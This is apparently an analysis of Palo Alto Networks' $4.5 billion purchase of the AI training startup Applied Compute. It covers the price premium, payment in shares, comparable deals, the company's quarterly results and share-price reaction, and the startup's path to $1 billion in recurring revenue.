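A buyer usually pays more per share for a whole company than investors pay for a small stake. Palo Alto Networks will be able to dismiss Applied Compute's chief executive, combine its product with another or move its researchers to different work, none of which an investor with 5% can do. Existing shareholders also usually want a higher price before they give up their share of future growth.

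Palo Alto Networks also agreed to buy CyberArk, paying 26% more than its average share price over ten days before news of the deal affected it, according to TelecomTV. Adding the same premium to Applied Compute's $3.25 billion valuation gives about $4.1 billion, which would account for roughly two thirds of the rise. If the November valuation was pre-money, adding 26% to $3.6 billion gives $4.54 billion, almost exactly the deal price.

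The comparison is approximate. CyberArk's shares traded every day, so their price reflected the latest news, whereas Applied Compute's valuation came from a negotiation with a few investors, probably in September.

Startup investors also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. A valuation counts every share at the price of a preferred share, so it tends to overstate what employees' ordinary shares are worth. For employees, the premium in this sale could therefore be considerably more than 38%.

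A control premium probably explains part of the price, but it is hard to separate from the startup's growth. Palo Alto Networks may have added 26% to an old valuation or a smaller premium to a newer, higher one, and the total could be the same.

### Paying with expensive shares

Palo Alto Networks bought back about 6.8 million of its shares in February 2026 at an average of $147.69, according to a company filing reproduced on *Live Feeds*. The deal counted its shares at $337.16 in November, so each one could buy almost 2.3 times as much as in February. At the February price, $4.5 billion would have required about 30.5 million new shares, or 3.7% of the present total.

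This makes a high dollar price easier for the buyer to accept. Its managers have a good reason to pay in shares if they think the stock market is valuing their company generously, but they should prefer cash if they think the shares are still cheap, because paying in shares would give the sellers part of any future rise.

The company could probably have paid in cash. It reported first-quarter revenue of $3.44 billion and an adjusted free cash flow margin of 56.2%, which comes to about $1.9 billion in free cash flow. The first quarter usually brings in more cash than the others, but $4.5 billion would still be less than a year's free cash flow.

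Sellers may also demand a higher price when they can't immediately turn the payment into money. If Applied Compute's owners would have accepted 10% less in cash, the equivalent cash price would be $4.05 billion, a 25% premium over $3.25 billion. But shares also have advantages for sellers, because American tax law often lets them postpone tax until they sell the shares, and they benefit if Palo Alto Networks grows.

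The form of payment and the rise in Palo Alto Networks' share price are well documented. There is no direct evidence that either raised the purchase price, since neither company has said what Applied Compute would have cost in cash.

### What the researchers are worth

The price is about $45 million for each of Applied Compute's roughly 100 people, although much of it pays for software, customers and contracts. AI researchers have become expensive to hire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At those rates, a buyer could spend billions hiring a similar team one person at a time, and would still have to build the training platform.

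Palo Alto Networks' ranking of the nine providers and Patil's planned post suggest that the company wanted the team. But Nvidia, Elad Gil and the other November investors also knew how scarce such people were, so the $3.25 billion valuation already reflected that scarcity. The researchers can explain a higher price only if they are worth more to Palo Alto Networks than to an independent Applied Compute.

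They might be, because the buyer can use their work in products it already sells. For example, a model that sorted security alerts a little better could help sell many of those products at once, whereas Applied Compute would have to find a new customer for each improvement.

The team's value also depends on how long its members stay. If ten important researchers left after a year to start another company, as Applied Compute's founders left OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks would still have the code but might struggle to keep improving it. The vesting terms would show how well Palo Alto Networks has protected itself against such departures.

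### Talks during the funding round

Applied Compute announced its funding on 3 November and its sale 15 days later. A buyer normally needs several weeks to examine a company's contracts, accounts and software, and Palo Alto Networks had compared possible suppliers before that. The companies were therefore probably talking before 3 November, although neither Riley nor Dina says when the companies first discussed a sale.

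The funding round would look expensive for the startup's existing owners if acquisition talks had already begun. If the $3.25 billion valuation was post-money, they sold 10.8% of the company for $350 million, and Palo Alto Networks valued the same stake at $485 million two weeks later. They might have delayed the round if they had expected an offer that high.

But investors had probably agreed on the price in September, and the founders may have been unable or unwilling to go back on it. They also couldn't be sure that Palo Alto Networks would sign.

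The funding may also have helped them in the negotiations. A startup with $350 million doesn't need to accept the first offer, because it can afford to keep renting chips and hiring researchers on its own. Palo Alto Networks would have had to offer clearly more than the new investors had just paid. This is a plausible reason for a higher price, but no public account of the negotiations supports it.

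Rival bidders may also have pushed up the price. Nvidia, for instance, invested in Applied Compute, uses its services, and had recently bought another company in the open-weight business. But Dina and Riley don't mention any other bidder. The nine providers that Palo Alto Networks compared were possible suppliers, and having that choice would normally help it negotiate a lower price.

### What similar companies cost

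The price is lower than several recent valuations of companies that run AI models. Modal, which supplies Applied Compute with sandboxes, raised $750 million at a valuation of $15.75 billion in October (Deutscher, 2026, *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation*). Baseten raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $13 billion (The Star, 2026, *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution*). Their rival Together AI raised $800 million in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*).

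Young companies have attracted high prices too. Gimlet Labs, which works on AI inference, raised $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times the previous valuation recorded by the data company PitchBook. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes a round in three parts. In deals like this, investors sometimes pay a lower price in the early parts while the company announces the highest one, so the announced valuation may be higher than the average valuation at which they invested.

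Outright purchases are a better comparison, because their prices include control of the company. Nvidia agreed in August to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a news item on the same page as The Information's article *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*. The page also lists a $2.5 billion valuation for Instinct, then a four-month-old AI assistant startup.

| Company | Transaction | Value |
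|---|---|---|
| Modal | Funding round, October 2026 | $15.75 billion |
| Baseten | Funding round, by July 2026 | $13 billion |
| Hugging Face | Agreed purchase by Nvidia, August 2026 | $12.9 billion |
| Applied Compute | Agreed purchase by Palo Alto Networks, November 2026 | $4.5 billion |
| Chronosphere | Purchase by Palo Alto Networks, agreed in late 2025 | $3.35 billion |
| Gimlet Labs | Funding round | About $3 billion |

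Applied Compute's researchers specialise in the training that Palo Alto Networks wanted for its own products. If Palo Alto Networks had mainly wanted to be paid for running models, it could have tried to buy a larger supplier such as Baseten, but that would have been a much bigger commitment. Buying Baseten at $13 billion, with no premium, would have taken about 38.6 million shares, or 4.7% of those outstanding.

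The price is high relative to Applied Compute's revenue, however. Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Chronosphere for about 21 times its annual recurring revenue, which was more than $160 million. At the same multiple, Applied Compute would be worth about $2.1 billion, less than half the agreed price.

Applied Compute's run rate may also include one-off work, which would make 45 times revenue look more expensive, while further growth would make it look less so. If the run rate doubles again before the deal closes, the price will be 22.5 times revenue, close to what Chronosphere cost. If it stays at $100 million until then, Palo Alto Networks will have paid more than twice as much per dollar of revenue as it did for Chronosphere, and the case for the price will depend entirely on its forecast that the business will eventually bring in more than $1 billion a year.

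## What did the quarterly results show, and how did investors react?

Palo Alto Networks did much better than analysts had expected in the quarter to 31 October 2026, the first of its fiscal 2027. Revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $3.44 billion. But a large part of the growth came from companies it had bought, and under standard American accounting rules, known as GAAP, it made very little operating profit. AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026) gives these figures:

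| | Quarter to October 2026 | Analysts expected | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,445 million | $3,310 million | $2,474 million |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $1.05 | $0.97 | $0.93 |
| GAAP earnings per share | $0.57 | – | $0.47 |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1,059 million | – | $746 million |
| GAAP operating profit | $96 million | – | $309 million |
| Adjusted free cash flow | $1,937 million | – | $1,713 million |

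Investors also watch annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of customers' subscriptions. Palo Alto Networks' ARR from its newer "next-generation security" (NGS) products reached $9.73 billion in October, 66% more than a year earlier.

Customers had also signed contracts for $21.0 billion of products and services that the company had yet to deliver, according to secwatch.observer. That was up 35% from a year earlier but slightly below the $21.2 billion reported for July in 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026). A small dip is common after a financial year ends, because salespeople hurry to close contracts before then.

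### How much of the growth was bought

CyberArk and Chronosphere didn't yet belong to Palo Alto Networks in October 2025, so all of their revenue counts as growth. CyberArk's business had revenue of $1.26 billion in fiscal 2026, counting the months before the purchase, according to 金融界. That is $315 million in an average quarter, and the business has grown since. Chronosphere's recurring revenue, more than $160 million a year when Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy it, adds roughly $40 million a quarter or more. Together the two probably brought in $400 million to $450 million in the October quarter. A simple formula removes that from the growth rate:

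growth of existing business = (revenue − purchased revenue) ÷ revenue a year earlier − 1

On this estimate, the existing business grew by 21% to 23%. If nearly all of the purchased revenue is recurring and counts towards NGS ARR, it accounts for $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion of the total. Without it, NGS ARR would have grown by 35% to 39% rather than 66%.

These are still high growth rates for a company of this size, and they suggest that the existing business is growing faster. 金融界 reports that revenue from network and AI security, by far the company's largest business, rose 17% to $8.35 billion in fiscal 2026. Revenue from Cortex, its software for detecting and responding to attacks, rose 25% to $1.92 billion.

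### The raised forecast

Palo Alto Networks raised its forecast for fiscal 2027, which MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock soars* (2026) compares with what analysts had expected:

| | September forecast | November forecast | Analysts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14.10–14.20 billion | $14.52–14.57 billion | $14.17 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $4.16–4.19 | $4.26–4.30 | $4.18 |
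| NGS ARR in July 2027 | $11.075–11.175 billion | $11.475–11.525 billion | – |

Palo Alto Networks raised the midpoint of its full-year revenue forecast by $395 million. About $140 million of the increase came from the October quarter, when revenue beat the company's September forecast of $3.30 billion to $3.31 billion. The company expects the other $255 million or so in the remaining nine months.

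The earnings forecast for those months improved much less. Its midpoint rose by 10.5 cents a share, but about 8 cents of that came from the October quarter. Palo Alto Networks may plan to spend most of the extra revenue, or it may be leaving itself room to beat the forecast again.

AktienCheck considers it a risk that Palo Alto Networks expects NGS ARR to grow by only 26% to 27% over the fiscal year, after 66% in the latest quarter. Most of that drop is due to the different starting points of the two rates. The forecast starts from the $9.1 billion of July 2026, which already included CyberArk and Chronosphere, whereas the 66% is measured from an earlier figure that didn't. To reach $11.5 billion, the company has to add about $590 million a quarter, slightly less than the roughly $630 million it added between July and October.

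### Why the GAAP margin was only 3%

Adjusted operating profit was 30.7% of revenue, while GAAP operating profit was 2.8%, down from 12.5% a year earlier. The difference between the two measures grew from $437 million to $963 million.

Adjusted profit leaves out several costs that GAAP profit includes. The largest are usually stock-based pay, the expense of buying and combining companies, and amortization, which spreads the cost of acquired technology and customer relationships over the years the buyer expects to use them. If Palo Alto Networks assigned $8 billion of CyberArk's purchase price to such assets and spread it over eight years, GAAP operating profit would fall by $250 million a quarter, although no cash would leave the company.

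Investors can reasonably ignore amortization when estimating how much cash a business produces. Stock-based pay is harder to dismiss because it dilutes existing shareholders, and acquisition expenses are hard to treat as exceptional at a company that makes several acquisitions a year. Applied Compute would add to all three costs, so the deal could hurt GAAP profit much more than adjusted profit.

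GAAP net income was $482 million, but $457 million of it came from a one-off tax benefit connected with an old transaction. Before tax, the company earned only about $25 million, or roughly three cents a share.

More reassuringly, adjusted free cash flow rose 13%, although as a share of revenue it fell from 69.2% to 56.2%, partly because of costs related to CyberArk.

### AI products and the rush to patch

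Palo Alto Networks' main AI security product, Prisma AIRS, is still small. Alspach reports that it has reached nearly $170 million in ARR five quarters after its launch, and Arora called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history. With just over 1,000 customers, it averages somewhat less than $170,000 in ARR per customer. Prisma AIRS makes up less than 2% of the company's NGS ARR, so it can account for very little of the quarter's growth by itself.

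AI probably helped more by increasing demand for older kinds of security. The latest models are good at finding flaws in software, and Arora said on the call that IT departments couldn't keep up with the resulting fixes. He blamed hurried patches and settings changes for part of a recent series of outages at companies and governments, but didn't say which ones. He expects the heavy patching to continue for at least 18 months.

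A patch can cause an outage because it changes software that other systems depend on. If the insurer's claims website has a critical flaw, installing the fix at once might break the link to the payment system, but testing it for a week would leave the website open to attack. Palo Alto Networks sells a service called virtual patching, which blocks attempts to exploit the flaw while the insurer's staff test the real fix.

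Arora has an interest in this account because his company sells products that address the problem. But Catharine Trebnick, an outside analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, also sees the surge in flaws helping large security suppliers. "AI tools are surfacing vulnerabilities faster than companies can patch them," she told Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Palo Alto Networks Signs $4.5 Billion Deal For Applied Compute* (2026). She said this was pushing customers to use fewer security platforms.

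Trebnick's argument supports Palo Alto Networks' existing business, but a customer that replaces five security products with one supplier's platform has no particular reason to buy model training from that supplier too.

### How earlier acquisitions have gone

Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025 to add model scanning and other AI security tools to its products. Prisma AIRS has since grown quickly, which suggests that the company can turn a startup's technology into a product its sales force can sell. But Protect AI supplied only some of the technology in Prisma AIRS, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the acquisition.

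The $25 billion purchase of CyberArk was far larger. It gave Palo Alto Networks an identity security business, Idira, just as more AI agents began to need their own logins and permissions. Idira's revenue rose 21% in fiscal 2026, according to 金融界, and 23% in the October quarter, so the acquisition doesn't seem to have slowed its growth. But Palo Alto Networks paid about 20 times Idira's fiscal 2026 revenue, and at 23% annual growth that revenue would take more than three years to double.

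Palo Alto Networks paid $3.35 billion for Chronosphere, which makes monitoring software. Parameter describes a plan to combine that software with Cortex AgentiX, Palo Alto Networks' software for AI agents, so that agents could notice a slow system and trace the cause themselves. In September 2026 the company announced that it had also bought Console, whose software lets AI agents carry out routine work across a business. Palo Alto Networks said Console would also extend Cortex beyond security.

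Chronosphere and Console are the more useful comparisons for Applied Compute, because a company's security department wouldn't normally choose any of the three products. There is also the least evidence about them. Palo Alto Networks reports revenue for network and AI security, Cortex and Idira, so Chronosphere's sales are included in a larger total, and Console has belonged to the company for only a few months. Idira's good results show that Palo Alto Networks can run a large security business it has bought, but they are much weaker evidence that it can sell something outside security.

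### The share price

Palo Alto Networks' shares fell about 30% between their October high and Tuesday 17 November, when they reached a 20-week low during a wider fall in technology shares, according to *Palo Alto-Aktie +9%* (2026). On Wednesday they rose nearly 10% before the market closed. The company hadn't yet published its results or announced the deal, so the rise can't have been a response to either.

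Palo Alto Networks made the announcements after the market closed, and its shares rose more than 8% in late trading. The gain widened to 12% at one point, according to 东方财富网's *美股网络安全公司Palo Alto Networks盘后涨幅扩大至12%* (2026). On Thursday morning the shares were at $368.57, up 8.4% from Wednesday's close of about $340, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tech and cybersecurity names lead the open* (2026).

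The shares then rose much further. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks turns $10,000 into $521,637 since its 2012 IPO* (2026) calculated on 3 December that they had gained about 52-fold since their first day of trading. They closed that first day at $53.13, and each share has since split into six, so the gain implies a price of about $462. That is 36% above the price just before the deal became public, and above October's record.

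If the agreement fixes the number of shares, the 13.35 million shares Applied Compute's owners expect to receive would be worth about $6.2 billion at that price.

### Why the rise isn't a verdict on the deal

Investors learned about the results, the higher forecast and the purchase at almost the same time, so the share price shows only their combined effect. If, for example, the results and forecast alone would have raised the shares by 10%, the deal must have reduced that gain by 1.6 percentage points to Thursday morning's 8.4%. Investors who thought Applied Compute was worthless would cause a drop of about that size, because Palo Alto Networks would be giving away 1.6% of its value in new shares.

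The 8.4% gain could also mean that the results alone would have raised the shares by 5%. The deal would then have added the other 3.4 points, or about $9.5 billion at Wednesday's market value. In that case, investors would be valuing Applied Compute at about $14 billion, roughly three times its $4.5 billion price.

Analysts often try to isolate the effect of a company's own news by subtracting the change in similar companies' shares. On Thursday morning the security companies Rubrik and Zscaler were up 9.6% and 7.9%. Palo Alto Networks' gain was half a point larger than Zscaler's and 1.2 points smaller than Rubrik's. This comparison is imperfect because investors may have bought Rubrik and Zscaler after reading Palo Alto Networks' forecast of strong demand for security.

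The company also announced the Chronosphere deal alongside its results, in November 2025, and commentators disagreed about the reaction. Parameter blamed the acquisition for a fall in the shares. *Story Stocks* (2025) thought the company's forecast had probably disappointed investors because it only matched expectations.

The revenue forecasts could explain much of why investors sold the shares in 2025 and bought them in 2026, even if they had the same opinion of both acquisitions. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks raised the midpoint of its annual revenue forecast by about 0.1%, from $10.505 billion to $10.52 billion. In 2026 it raised the midpoint by 2.8%.

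The later rise to $462 is even harder to connect to Applied Compute. It added about $100 billion to Palo Alto Networks' market value in just over two weeks, more than 20 times the startup's price. The purchase could explain most of that gain only if investors expected an extraordinary return from it, whereas higher demand for security could affect the whole company, which has more than $14 billion in yearly revenue.

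## Can Applied Compute reach $1 billion in recurring revenue?

Applied Compute could plausibly reach $1 billion in recurring revenue by 2029, because some of its rivals have grown faster than that target requires. Making that revenue as profitable as a security subscription will be harder.

Dipak Golechha, the finance chief of Palo Alto Networks, told analysts that Applied Compute should add $1 billion to the company's NGS ARR by fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2029. Arora said it would be more than $1 billion. The formula for the growth this requires is:

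yearly growth factor = (target ÷ starting revenue)^(1 ÷ years)

From mid-November 2026 to the end of July 2029 is 2.7 years, and revenue has to grow tenfold, so the factor is 10^(1 ÷ 2.7), or about 2.35. At that steady pace, Applied Compute would pass these points:

| Date | Recurring revenue | Added over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | $100 million | – |
| July 2027 | $180 million | – |
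| July 2028 | $430 million | about $250 million |
| July 2029 | $1 billion | about $570 million |

Recurring revenue would have to double about every ten months. It recently doubled in three months, from the $50 million that Open Source For You's *Applied Compute In Talks For US$3 Billion Valuation* reported in August, so the plan allows for a sharp slowdown. But more than half of the $1 billion has to come in the final year, and investors won't know until late in the plan whether it is working.

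Rivals have grown faster from a higher starting point. Fireworks' annualised revenue rose from $250 million in October 2025 to $800 million in May 2026 (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*), and passed $1 billion by July. Modal's rose from $300 million in May to over $1 billion in October. These are the most successful companies in the field, though, and they grew during a surge in demand for open-weight models that may not last until 2029.

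If only $70 million of Applied Compute's run rate is recurring and the rest comes from one-off projects, its recurring revenue has to grow about 2.7-fold each year to reach $1 billion.

Even $1 billion would be a small part of Palo Alto Networks' recurring revenue goal. In September, before it announced the deal, the company reaffirmed its goal of $20 billion in NGS ARR for fiscal 2030, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2026* (2026). To reach that from the $11.5 billion it forecasts for July 2027, NGS ARR would have to grow about 20% a year. If Applied Compute contributed $1 billion, the other products would have to grow about 18% a year.

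### What a trillion tokens earns

A company that subscribes to a firewall normally pays the same in a quiet month as in a busy one. Income from inference rises and falls with customers' use. At 10 cents per million tokens, Applied Compute's trillion tokens a day would earn:

1,000,000 million tokens × $0.10 × 365 days = $36.5 million a year

That is just over a third of its $100 million run rate. The rest would have to come from training and consulting.

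Ten cents per million tokens is a realistic average for a large supplier. Fireworks processed 13 trillion tokens a day in early 2026, according to Activant Capital's *Inference Platforms* (2026), when its annualised revenue was between $250 million and $800 million. If all of that revenue came from inference, Fireworks earned between 5 and 17 cents per million tokens, and less if some of it did not.

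To bring in $1 billion a year in revenue from inference alone at 10 cents per million tokens, Applied Compute would need to process about 27 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Fireworks says it handles now. If the price per token halved every year until July 2029, it would need to process almost 180 trillion a day by then.

Applied Compute would find it hard to reach $1 billion from ordinary customers like the insurer in the earlier examples. The insurer's claims agent costs $174 a day to run and the supervisory model another $60, or about $85,000 a year in total. Applied Compute would need 11,700 such insurers, equal to about one in six of Palo Alto Networks' customers. If each also spent $500,000 a year on training, 1,700 would be enough. The business therefore depends on a few very heavy users of AI, or on customers who pay to retrain their models regularly.

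Palo Alto Networks also has to decide how to count revenue that changes every month. If storms double the insurer's claims in October and Palo Alto Networks multiplies that month's bill by 12, ARR from the insurer doubles too, although the claims will return to normal in November. Golechha promised more detail once the deal closes.

Palo Alto Networks already has some experience with usage-based pricing. It charges Prisma AIRS customers for the tokens the product inspects, and Arora said the company would soon measure and charge for more of the traffic that AI agents send through its network products.

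### Margins

Palo Alto Networks' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its products, was 75.2% in the October quarter. An inference supplier also has to pay for chips, including idle ones. Suppose the insurer buys $100 worth of tokens, and the chips to produce them cost $50 when always busy. If the chips are idle half the time, the same tokens cost the supplier $100, leaving no profit.

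Applied Compute's closest rivals are private and don't publish their accounts. Renbarger and Weber write that investors have long worried about these companies having to keep rented chips running in case requests arrive, while the large clouds own theirs. One sceptical investor thought venture capitalists were simply valuing the companies at a multiple of revenue and assuming that margins didn't matter.

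At an assumed gross margin of 45%, $1 billion of revenue would leave Applied Compute $450 million to pay for research, sales and administration. The same revenue from an average Palo Alto Networks product would leave about $750 million.

Golechha expects the purchase to lower Palo Alto Networks' operating margin by up to one percentage point in fiscal 2027 and up to two in fiscal 2028, before the margin returns to 29% or 30% in fiscal 2029. One point of this year's forecast revenue is about $145 million, although the company will own the startup for at most half the year. If revenue grows to $17 billion next year, two points would be $340 million. The company is allowing for up to about $485 million in lost operating profit over the two years, before the expected $1 billion in recurring revenue.

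### Where the chips come from

Applied Compute rents its computing. Arora told analysts that it had three-year contracts with large providers, which he didn't name. The company brings about $500 million in cash and prepaid computing, so Palo Alto Networks is in effect paying about $4 billion for the rest of the business.

A three-year contract secures chips during a shortage, but if prices fell, Applied Compute would still be paying the old price in 2028 while a new rival rented the same chips for less.

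Palo Alto Networks plans to add its own capacity gradually, reaching at least 100 megawatts within three to five years. It expects to invest less than $3 billion by the end of fiscal 2030, mostly in GPUs and servers. If each GPU uses two kilowatts, including cooling, 100 megawatts would power about 50,000 GPUs.

Renting 50,000 GPUs at the $2 an hour assumed earlier would cost $876 million a year. Buying them at an assumed $50,000 each, including servers, would cost $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year over five years. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $70 million a year. If Applied Compute needed all of this capacity to earn $1 billion, it would have $124 million left if it rented and about $430 million if it bought, before paying for buildings and staff.

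Owning the chips is cheaper only if customers keep them busy for most of the five years. Arora plans to find the customers first, using rented capacity, and then build. That is sensible, though the company may have to order chips long before it knows how much customers will use.

John DiFucci, an analyst at Guggenheim, pointed out on the call how different this was from the company's current business and asked whether Arora had experience with computing infrastructure. Arora joked that he had made a career of doing things he had no experience in, then said the company could get 100 to 150 megawatts from specialist providers and would need its own infrastructure expertise only if it grew to gigawatts.

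### The competition

Fireworks and Together AI have both passed $1 billion in ARR, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). Deutscher reports that Modal's annualised revenue has also passed $1 billion. Baseten had reportedly reached $600 million by the end of May. All four are several times the size of Applied Compute.

| Company | What it mainly offers | Size in 2026 |
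|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Running open-weight models and training custom ones | Over $1 billion in ARR |
| Together AI | Shared and dedicated inference, and clusters of GPUs for training | Over $1 billion in ARR; valued at $8.3 billion |
| Modal | Sandboxes, GPU clusters and inference | Over $1 billion in annualised revenue |
| Baseten | Running customers' custom models | About $600 million in ARR in May |
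| CoreWeave | Large-scale GPU rental, and inference | More than half of its chips serve inference |
| Prime Intellect | Open-source RL software, practice environments and rented computing | – |
| Thinking Machines | Tinker, a service for training open-weight models with LoRA, and its own model, Inkling | – |

Applied Compute's main strength is training, but its rivals are moving into that too. Modal gets nearly a third of its revenue from sandboxes like those it supplies to Applied Compute. Deutscher reports that Modal also plans services for reinforcement learning and post-training, which would make it a competitor as well as a supplier. Together AI already rents out clusters with thousands of GPUs on which customers can train open-weight models, and it discounts inference by up to half for customers who can wait for the answers, Deutscher found in July.

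Renbarger and Weber warn that inference companies offer such similar products that customers may switch to whichever is cheapest. Training gives Applied Compute some protection, since a new supplier would have to learn how the insurer's graders and harness work. But Harvey trained two models with Applied Compute and then a third, Tenet, with Fireworks, so even a customer with a successful project will try another supplier.

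The large cloud providers may be Applied Compute's most dangerous competitors, because many big companies already keep their records with them. Amazon Web Services processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire prior history, according to Activant Capital. In December 2025, Amazon introduced Nova Forge, which lets customers mix their own data into the training of Amazon's Nova models. An insurer that stores its claims files with Amazon could use Nova Forge without sending those files to a new supplier.

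Developers of closed models also compete for this work. In 2025, OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies tasks and a grader, and OpenAI trains the model but keeps the weights.

None of these competitors has Palo Alto Networks' position in security. If supervisory models work well, Applied Compute could charge more than a supplier that only runs models. Without them, it would be a small company selling much the same service as several larger ones.

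### What Palo Alto Networks adds

Palo Alto Networks has a good recent record of selling acquired products to its customers. In the October quarter it sold Idira to more than 100 of them for the first time, its best result since it bought CyberArk. If it sold Applied Compute's platform to 100 new customers in each of the nine quarters from May 2027 to July 2029, those 900 customers would have to spend an average of $1 million a year each to add $900 million.

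Some of its customers could afford that. In the same quarter, the company signed an $83 million contract with a financial institution and a $46 million contract with a consulting firm. The consulting firm's contract included the company's largest sale of Prisma AIRS so far.

Idira is a security product, though, so a closer comparison is observability, the monitoring business that came with Chronosphere. Its ARR roughly quadrupled in a year. Golechha said this included around $100 million or more from a single large AI developer that had switched from another supplier. This shows that the company can expand a business outside security, but also how much one customer can change the result. One contract of that size would double Applied Compute's present revenue.

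Trust could matter as much as sales reach. Palo Alto Networks' ownership would ease customers' worries about relying on a team of 100 people. Banks and governments have already approved the company as a supplier. They would still have to approve the new platform, but would probably do so more readily than if an unfamiliar startup were selling it.

This matters most for regulated buyers, which are missing from Applied Compute's list of named customers and are slow to buy. If a bank starts talks in May 2027, takes a year to approve the platform and then runs a six-month trial, it will begin paying for full use in November 2028, with only nine months left to help reach the target.

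### What the purchase could cost

Semgrep, like Microsoft, is an Applied Compute customer that competes with Palo Alto Networks. The problem may be more serious for Semgrep, because Palo Alto Networks sells code security too. After the deal closes, Semgrep would be improving its product on a competitor's platform, using labelled findings that the competitor would like to have. A contract can forbid Palo Alto Networks to look at the data, but Semgrep could avoid the worry by moving to Fireworks.

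Palo Alto Networks' existing customers may have similar doubts. Fatima Boolani, an analyst at Citi, asked Arora whether the deal would weaken the company's position as a neutral supplier of security to the AI industry. He replied that companies first needed a complete product from one supplier, as Apple provides.

This answers a different question from Boolani's. An integrated product may be better, but companies that run AI models must still decide whether to buy security from a competitor. Arora said on the same call that specialist AI clouds were buying more of his company's firewalls, and some of those clouds also sell inference. The AI developer that moved to Chronosphere may have even more reason to object, since Applied Compute offers companies a way to replace some of their closed models with cheaper ones. Losing that developer could cost Palo Alto Networks about as much ARR as Applied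 Compute now brings in.

The researchers may also have too little time for outside customers. Palo Alto Networks expects to have 100 researchers by the end of the year and is training models for more than 35 uses in its own security products. If each of those models kept three researchers busy, nobody would be left to work with an outside customer such as an insurer. The company can train the models one after another, but the time spent on them would still delay other work.

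This work could be worth a great deal without counting towards the $1 billion, because its revenue would normally appear under existing products such as Cortex. Arora said improving the company's AI would be a win even if nothing else came of the deal.

Researchers who joined a startup may leave if they spend most of their time on firewalls. Losing the founders would attract the most attention, but losing the few people who keep the training system running could do more immediate damage.

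Large companies also take longer to make decisions. The best open-weight model can change within weeks, and Applied Compute has so far been free to adopt a new one as soon as it tests well. If Palo Alto Networks requires a three-month security review for every new model, customers will often be training on one that rivals have already replaced. Some of that caution would be justified, especially for Chinese models, and regulated customers may prefer it, though a coding startup probably wouldn't.

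### Could the business dwarf cybersecurity?

Arora told analysts he hoped this was the right bet. He then said, in remarks quoted by Dina, that if it worked, the new business would "dwarf" what the company does in cybersecurity. He was describing the best outcome and gave no date for it.

The official target is far more modest. If Applied Compute reached $1 billion in July 2029 and kept growing 2.35 times a year, it would reach $20 billion in early 2033. That is the NGS ARR that Palo Alto Networks wants by 2030. Very few companies grow that fast for six years.

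The market might be large enough. If open-weight models brought in about $130 billion of the $1 trillion in token revenue that Arora expects by 2029, Applied Compute would need less than 1% of that $130 billion to reach its $1 billion target, but about 15% to reach $20 billion.

Higher revenue wouldn't necessarily mean higher profit either. At a 40% gross margin, $20 billion of revenue produces $8 billion in gross profit. A security business with a 75% gross margin produces the same gross profit from $10.7 billion of revenue.

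Palo Alto Networks could also benefit from growth in AI without running any models. Arora expects companies to spend 3% to 5% as much on securing tokens as on buying them, which would be $30 billion to $50 billion a year if token revenue reaches $1 trillion. The security market is smaller than the token market, but the company already sells Prisma AIRS in it, and inspecting tokens should require fewer chips than generating them. The forecast is therefore at least as strong an argument for that product as for buying Applied Compute.

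### Signs to watch until the end of 2028

The first useful information should come when the deal closes. Palo Alto Networks could then explain how it converts usage into ARR and how much of the $100 million qualifies. Golechha spoke of the business becoming another segment. Investors will be able to follow Applied Compute's progress directly only if Palo Alto Networks reports the unit's revenue and profit separately instead of combining them with Cortex's.

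If Applied Compute is on a steady path to $1 billion in recurring revenue, Palo Alto Networks should report about $180 million for fiscal 2027, in results due in late summer 2027, and about $430 million a year later. Bundled contracts could make both figures hard to interpret. If an insurer pays $3 million for firewalls and a claims model together, Palo Alto Networks has some freedom to decide how much of that counts as Applied Compute's recurring revenue. The number of customers paying at least $1 million a year for training and inference would be a better measure.

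If a new customer such as a bank, hospital or insurer publicly reports using a custom model for everyday work, that would be the first good evidence that Palo Alto Networks can sell these models outside the technology industry. If Microsoft and Semgrep stay through 2028, that would suggest that Applied Compute's loss of neutrality did little harm.

Spending on chips is harder to interpret. If it grows faster than revenue, the company may have signed large customers who haven't started using the service, or it may be building ahead of demand. Gross margin should show which within a few quarters, because idle chips would lower it.
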